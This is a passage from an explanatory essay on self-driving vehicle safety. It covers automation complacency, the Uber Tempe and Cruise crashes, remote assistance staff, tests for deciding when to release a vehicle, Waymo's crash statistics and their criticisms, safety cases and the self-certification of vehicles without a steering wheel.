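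Staying alert while watching a machine that almost never fails is hard. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it kept changing.

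Better software makes the safety driver's job harder because failures become rarer. Suppose a test car needs its safety driver to intervene once every 10,000 km, and the driver spends six hours a day in it at an average of 40 km/h. The driver will see a failure about once every 42 working days. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, the driver will wait more than a year for a failure and then have a second or two to deal with it.

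People who have stopped paying attention also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a motorway simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car prompted them. There was no emergency, and people probably react faster in one, but a car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres in five seconds.

A team that knows this and still relies on one person to watch the road is accepting the crashes that person will fail to prevent, and choosing who is likely to get the blame for them.

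### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

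| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle", first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The label changed to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the car planned to steer around her |
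| 1.2 | The label changed to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay before any braking began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings. Yet Uber used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to look out for such pedestrians, so the company knew its cars would encounter them.

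Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the car waited for the software to check the hazard or the safety driver to take over. It didn't warn the driver when the wait began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision after the delay, it didn't brake hard, even to soften the impact.

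By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 28 km/h if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and if the brakes had responded instantly. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have raised the impact speed to around 50 km/h even without the delay. The delay and the limit both made the ride smoother but put people outside the car in more danger. Uber later removed the delay and let braking build up four times as quickly, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 40 km/h.

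The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent test with a dummy also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. Uber and Volvo resolved the conflict between the systems within nine months of the crash.

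That left Vasquez as the last protection. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, who had a simpler tablet for taking notes. This change allowed Uber to run more cars. A second person could have spotted Herzberg or noticed that Vasquez was looking at a phone.

Vasquez was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. But Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times before, and the fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

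Uber could have foreseen this. Its cars had cameras pointing at the driver, and in the year to February 2018 it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but still rarely reviewed the video, usually after someone had reported a problem. It had no safety department or formal safety plan, and the head of operations, who handled safety, had no safety experience. An employee had warned executives about the testing programme days before the crash.

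The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The plea agreement allows the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completes probation, according to ABC15. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since she broke a rule she knew and told investigators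 she had been using the work tablet, although the tablet's data contradicted this. But the people who removed her colleague and approved the braking delay had months to reconsider their decisions, and none of them was charged.

### Meaningful human control

Vasquez sat at the wheel and could have stopped the car at any moment, but it is doubtful that anyone controlled it. The theory of meaningful human control, which Suryana and colleagues used in their interviews, has two conditions. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set them out in 2018, and Martinho and colleagues summarise them. Under the tracking condition, a vehicle's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or operate it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can really do and be able to bear moral responsibility for its actions.

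The Uber car failed the tracking condition because a person in the road is a reason to slow down, and the car took more than four seconds after detecting one to recognise an emergency. Doing what the designers programmed is not enough for tracking. The car held back from braking as programmed, but the designers wanted to prevent needless braking for false alarms, and presumably none of them thought a smooth ride was worth hitting a pedestrian at 63 km/h.

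The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. This suggests that one person understood the car well enough to be responsible for it. But she also needed a realistic chance of staying alert, and Uber had not properly recognised how hard that would be. The engineers knew about the braking delay and the managers knew that each car had only one driver, but Uber had no safety specialist whose job was to consider the two together.

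The theory requires a car to respond to the right reasons on "a sufficient number of occasions", in Martinho and colleagues' summary, but doesn't say how many, so a team can't turn it directly into a pass mark. For each hazard on its list, the team can still write down which person could prevent it, how much time they would have and what they would probably be doing at that moment. For a pedestrian crossing in the dark, Uber would have had to write down that one driver, on the 74th lap of a route, would have a few seconds to act.

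### Remote assistance

A driverless robotaxi has no safety driver, but remote assistance staff respond to queries the car sends or suggest a path, working from an office that may be thousands of kilometres away. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff, and later published their replies. One reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the job to that of a dispatcher. Aurora's staff can advise a driverless lorry about an unusual road closure, for example, but can't steer, brake or accelerate it.

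Staff also help after crashes. When the Waymo car hit the girl in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars. As a last resort, they may take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and move it at up to 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stranded car to move off a fast road at 3 km/h, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

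Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They don't watch the cars continuously, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that safety drivers do. The arrangement works as long as few cars need help at once. If a power cut left 1,000 cars needing help with dead traffic lights at the same time, and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

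Outsiders can't tell how close the companies are to such limits because all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Even if that is true, a regulator would need the figure to judge whether there are enough agents. Markey (2026) has urged NHTSA to investigate.

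Training and working conditions vary between companies. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage hurried answers.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The other six companies keep all these staff in the United States. Markey's office objects that distance adds delay, and Waymo's figures show a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds from abroad, compared with 150 from its American centres. A car at 40 km/h travels about a metre in the extra tenth of a second. This matters much less when agents are advising a stopped car than it would if they were driving. Research cited by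 Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows a more serious weakness in relying on remote staff. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

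The mistake more likely came from the agent glancing at a picture and misreading it than from delay or the lack of an American licence, the two possibilities Markey's office asked about. The agent was in Michigan, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose signals stayed on. When a wrong answer could endanger children, the company could require two agents to agree before the car moves, and accept the longer wait.

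### Who has the last word

Waymo and most of the other companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. That protection works when the car's own sensors contradict the advice, for example when an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it. It is much weaker when the car has requested an answer because its software has low confidence in its own, as in Austin, where the car had no good reason to reject the "no".

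Companies have disagreed about whether the vehicle should make the final decision. In company reports from 2018 and 2019, Martinho and colleagues found that Mercedes-Benz and Intel left it to the vehicle, while AutoX let remote operators correct or overwrite the software's decisions. The vehicle has a more current view of the street than a remote operator, and an intruder who broke into the network could do less harm if the car could reject commands. But software can make a wrong decision with high confidence, as seems to have happened when Waymo's cars entered a closed construction zone, and a person should be able to overrule it in such cases. Martinho and colleagues also point out that operators of very reliable systems tend to lose track of the situation, so the person overruling the car may have less information than its software.

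A team could divide authority between remote staff and the car's software. Staff could order any car to stop, at a place the software rates as safe, and the software could reject any instruction to move. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily, and a few would block traffic, but no car would move forward unless both the agent and the software allowed it. This rule would have made no difference in Austin, where both allowed the car to go.

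### Driver assistance sold to owners

Owners of cars with driver assistance have to supervise software without the weeks of training Vasquez had. Nobody limits their hours, and some will have learned what the system does mainly from its name. The NTSB's Tempe report warns that names such as Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot can add to public confusion about how much the car does. Markey's office goes further and calls Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver must supervise constantly.

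Tesla states on its website that the driver must supervise, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). But many more people see a product's name than read the explanation beneath it, and a company should change a name that its own explanation has to contradict. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a similar view in December 2025, when it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers. In February 2026 it dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licences after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla now calls the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The company's advertising has also been an issue in civil verdicts against it.

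NHTSA has concentrated on how Tesla's system behaves. Besides its inquiry into crashes in glare and fog, it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua says the reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In June 2026 the agency began examining a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that a driver-assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), but the driver's statement alone doesn't establish that it was.

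An accurate name corrects a false belief about what the system can do, but it doesn't prevent complacency. Vasquez knew her car needed supervision. An owner who knows this equally well may still lose focus after six months without an error, so the car has to check whether the driver is paying attention. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking. A camera can follow the driver's eyes, but someone can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

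After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to detect inattention better and alert the driver. Uber adopted a stricter version for its own staff after the Tempe crash, with a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Private owners have no supervisor, but a carmaker can make the car slow down when the driver ignores a warning, and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the journey if this keeps happening. Some buyers would find that irritating and choose a more lenient brand, so regulators have good reason to set the same minimum for every manufacturer.

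## Deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough to release

Before a company takes the safety drivers out of its test cars, someone has to decide whether the software still needs a person on board to catch its mistakes. Nobody can show that the software will never make a mistake, so the team needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

### Four tests for release

The best-known test is whether the vehicle is safer than the average human driver. The German ethics code applies this test in calling for a positive balance of risks. The average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it without driving especially well. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter goal, that vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

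Waymo uses a different standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. Its team breaks down the possible hazards, sets a limit for each and checks the evidence against those limits before release. The European Commission's experts added a fairness test, under which no category of road user may face more risk than before.

The same vehicle can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the earlier invented city, self-driving cars would cut injuries from 100 a year to 80 but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 12. Suppose also that careful drivers would cause only 60 injuries, and that 5 of the 80 come from a known software fault that engineers could fix in a month.

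| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 80 injuries against 100 | Pass |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | 80 injuries against 60 | Fail |
| No group worse off | 12 injured cyclists against 10 | Fail |
| No unreasonable risk | A known fault that the company could fix cheaply | Fail |

If three of the five people injured because of the fault are cyclists, fixing it reduces the totals to 75 people and 9 cyclists. The cars then pass every test except the comparison with careful drivers. A company that applied only the first test would have released the cars a month earlier, and the fault would have injured some cyclists during that month.

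### How many miles it takes

Even the easiest test is hard to apply to deaths, because they are rare. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (160 million km) when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,000 passes of a cyclist. If the death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−rn). For 95% confidence, this chance must fall to 5%:

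e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 2.996 / r

With a fatality rate *r* of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for up to ten fatal crashes. It also cites an estimate by RAND, the research institute where Kalra worked, that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles.

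Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Most of the statistical evidence about deaths therefore has to come after release, from cars already in public use.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At their recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, they passed 275 million in early July. But the 275-million-mile threshold applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as a single category. Its figures imply three such crashes. In August, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo may have had no responsibility for his death, but statistics on human drivers include such crashes too.

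The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads. A better one comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The study covers 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, on ordinary roads in the urban areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six fatal crashes by June. If it had at most one, its rate is lower than the human rate with 95% confidence. Two would be slightly too many to reach that confidence level. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

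Results for individual cities can also rest on very few crashes. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, meaning its vehicles had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet just as safe as they are would still have a 15% chance of having none.

### Waymo's safety figures

For less severe outcomes, Waymo has plenty of data. From the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, it counts those with an injury or a deployed airbag, regardless of fault. It compares them with police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them.

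By this method, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with an injury, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (3 instead of 58). Waymo can't always get the police report it needs to classify an injury as serious, but even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death would still be 78%.

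The table shows the main types of crash in which someone was injured.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
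| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver ran into a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often per mile than they hit human-driven ones, so Waymo's cars don't seem to be causing extra crashes by braking abruptly.

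The IIHS study matters because its three researchers, rather than Waymo, decided which crashes to count. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one, settling disagreements by discussion. They counted 64 such crashes over 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

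The IIHS study couldn't establish whether cyclists were safer. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer figures cover five times the distance and show a clear reduction. If the human comparison is sound, they should be enough to establish that Waymo has a lower rate of crashes that injure cyclists in these cities.

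### Criticisms of the comparison

How much safer Waymo looks depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Applying Waymo's correction raises it to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense city streets, where crashes are more common. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than the human rate it uses, and still 64% lower than 1.87.

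Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old cars without automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims.

Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

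The comparison with all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues point out that having a lower crash rate than these drivers does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

Waymo's cars also drive on a different mix of roads than human drivers do. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. According to Quartz (2026), analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. None of Waymo's figures cover snow or freeways, so no one could have used them to foresee the problems that led to California's freeway ban.

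Critics also point out that a driverless car may be empty when it crashes, with nobody inside to injure. This was true of 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes by several companies' driverless cars with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that trigger airbags have fallen just as much as injuries. That is a good answer, although it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

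Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. If they have 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, they would increase total crashes if they drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, but that calculation is wrong. Robotaxis that replace private cars are unlikely to exceed this five-to-one ratio, but a robotaxi that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk however well it drives.

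When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records of human crashes work the same way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Such a crash would not count, even on a city street, if nothing touched the Waymo. The rule is fair only if robotaxis cause other drivers to swerve no more often than human drivers do.

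Companies also write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to determine from the reports who had hit whom, then compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the self-driving car had struck the other party, but the model's answer matched in only 7. People might do better, but the IIHS researchers also relied on the reports for the same purpose.

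The figures also combine many versions of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety engineers, one participant agrees with Koopman that the assumption that the system stays the same is normally wrong. The participant still finds the mileage calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under that generous assumption is clearly too optimistic. Waymo replies that its recent miles greatly outnumber the old ones, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little data for each.

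That was truer when the fleet was small. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in less than four weeks, so the company could check each major version for serious injuries within about a month if it didn't change the software during that time. The same check for fatal crashes would take about eight months at the human rate in the IIHS study.

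None of these results apply to other companies. Operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. They recommend that the government require mileage reports by month and location. Without that requirement, a company with a poor record can withhold its mileage.

### The driver who is always attentive

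Before release, Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary driver it calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The driver is sober and already looking at the danger when it arises. Engineers can recreate a dangerous situation in simulation, estimate when this driver would react and how hard they would brake, and check whether the software does better. They can do this for thousands of situations without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

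This is a harder test than matching the average driver, since real people are not always attentive. For the same reason, nobody can count the miles that always-attentive drivers cover, so the model works for individual situations but does not provide a crash rate.

Its main weakness, as with Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, is that it tests the reaction to a danger more than the driving that came before it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 40 km/h. With the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier, the car hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. An attentive driver at the same speed who takes a full second to react does so at about 33 km/h. But a careful driver who had slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked cars would have stopped in time, even with a one-second reaction.

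A team can fix the problem by assuming the imaginary driver is attentive and approaches at a careful speed. The company that builds the car also shouldn't be the only one to choose that driver's reaction time, because a driver who reacts more slowly makes any car look better.

### The argument for releasing early

A company could avoid many of these uncertainties by waiting until its cars are far better than any human driver. The argument against waiting is that people keep dying in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly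 accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

The argument for early release depends partly on whether experience on the road speeds up improvement, as an invented example shows. A country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars could take over a tenth of its driving, which now causes 4,000 of those deaths. Cars available today are 10% safer than human drivers, and in five years they will be 80% safer. Releasing today's cars now would save 400 lives a year, or 2,000 before the better cars arrive. If the experience gained on the road brought the better cars forward by a year, it would save another 2,800 lives.

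Early release can also delay the better cars. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost public confidence and had their programmes shut down after a single crash each. If a similar crash held back the 80% safer cars for three years, 9,600 more people would die. Early release is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a delay is below about one in five, or one in two if the gain from experience is included. This gives someone who favours early release to save lives a strong reason to be careful about it.

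Another objection is that early release moves risk onto people who did not agree to it, such as pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, have no choice about which self-driving cars they encounter. Supporters can fairly reply that pedestrians never agreed to drunk drivers either, and that the people who die during a delay did not agree to the delay. But a company that profits from the release should not decide for everyone. Elected authorities have more right to decide, particularly if they publish the evidence and can reverse the decision.

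An average can also hide new kinds of harm. In the example, the 400 lives saved each year might be the net result of 1,000 fewer deaths caused by drunk drivers and 600 more pedestrian deaths at night. If detectors miss children more often than adults, many of those 600 could be children. Real self-driving cars have already made mistakes that few people would make. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

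The case for early release is strongest when a company starts with a few cars on slow streets, reports the results for each group of road users, and expands only when those results are good. It is weak when a company puts thousands of cars on the road at once, because a serious fault could hurt many people before anyone noticed it.

### The safety case

Mileage can't prove a new vehicle safe before release, so developers need to combine it with other evidence. They do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain.

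For the robotaxi that passes cyclists, part of the argument might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car can overtake cyclists in this city without unreasonable risk.
- **Reasons:** it detects all kinds of cyclists, leaves enough room and waits when it cannot.
- **Evidence:** miss rates for each group, the 3,000 test passes, and a comparison of simulated gaps with measured ones.
- **Signs that the claim is wrong:** close passes recorded on the road, or complaints from cyclists.

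Under UL 4600, a company should keep checking its safety case, the argument that its vehicle is safe enough, after release. The standard also includes long lists of hazards to consider, and the company must justify leaving any out. But it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. A company could write a well-organised safety case for a vehicle that is not safe enough, and whether anyone notices depends on who reviews it.

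ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. Faults such as a broken sensor come under a separate standard, ISO 26262. Even with working cameras, computers and brakes, a car can drive into a construction site because its software misidentifies the barriers. ISO 21448 divides situations according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to address known hazards and search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. They can never be sure they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

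Waymo assesses each new software version against its own approval guidelines and uses the safety case to examine whether that process is sound. It treats its crash statistics as a check on the process after release, not as proof that a new version is safe. This approach is sensible, but outsiders mostly see the statistics.

UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment. The assessor should see the engineers' evidence, including failed tests, and be able to delay the launch. Assessors are less independent if their next contract depends on a favourable answer. A public summary would also help, because residents can't judge the decision if they know only that the company has a safety case.

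### Cars without a steering wheel

In the United States, no authority has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA sets safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Many of the standards assume a human driver, which causes a problem for cars without pedals or mirrors.

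Tesla certified that its Cybercab met every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day into the technical data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. DaSilva (2026) reports in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla insists federal rules on manual controls do not cover the car.

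Tesla's position makes some sense, since a brake pedal is of little use in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA seems to accept that the rules need updating and has begun work on eight changes, including to the standards for brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The existing rules remain in force until it finishes. If each manufacturer may decide which rules are out of date, a standard protects people only when the manufacturer agrees with it.

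Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, also certified its own vehicle at first. The vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated the certification. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads. An exemption takes longer than self-certification, but the company has to admit which standards its vehicle does not meet, and the regulator can set conditions before the public is exposed to it.

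For that reason, the exemption is the better route while the rules are out of date. But both routes mainly concern equipment, so a car could satisfy every standard for brakes, lights and mirrors and still fail to detect a child at dusk. NHTSA could ask for a safety case with each exemption request and have someone independent of the company assess it before the cars carry passengers.

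## Reporting incidents, stopping service and raising concerns

A pre-launch assessment covers only the software that exists at the time. A software update introduced the fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses in 2025, years after the company began carrying passengers. So after launch, a team has to keep looking for faults, judge how serious each one is and report it to the regulator. It also has to decide whether to limit the service during repairs, and show that the repair works before returning to normal service.

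Limiting service is often the hardest decision, because nobody may have been hurt yet. A rough calculation helps. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes three stopped school buses a week, one such pass in 200 would hit a child, and a fix will take six weeks. The cars would pass 18 more buses, and the chance of hitting at least one child would be:

1 − 0.995¹⁸ = 0.09, or 9%

The company could avoid most of this risk by keeping its cars off bus routes for a few hours on school days, though it would lose some fares. A real team would also have to guess the 1 in 200 figure. But even at 1 in 2,000, the chance of hitting a child is almost 1%, which is a lot to accept for six weeks of fares. Whoever makes the decision should not also be responsible for the company's revenue.

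### The Cruise crash and what regulators saw

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

The car pulled over because its software had classified the impact as a side collision and had not registered that a woman was underneath. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had her legs in view the whole time. The firm also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

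Another driver had caused the first collision, and Cruise might have survived as a company if it had described the crash fully. When its staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct. The staff planned to play the full video and let officials see for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen the video only up to the car's first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

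In a report published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no deliberate plan to deceive them. Because Cruise paid for the report, the criticisms of the company are more convincing than the finding that it had no such plan. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

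| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Fine of $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for Cruise, on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing permission to operate mattered far more. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The California Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as the only company that has lost its permits both for deployment and for testing without a human operator.

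Requiring every incident report to open with the worst thing the vehicle did could have prevented much of this. A video can support that statement but should not replace it, because the official watching may not know what to look for.

### Waymo and the school buses

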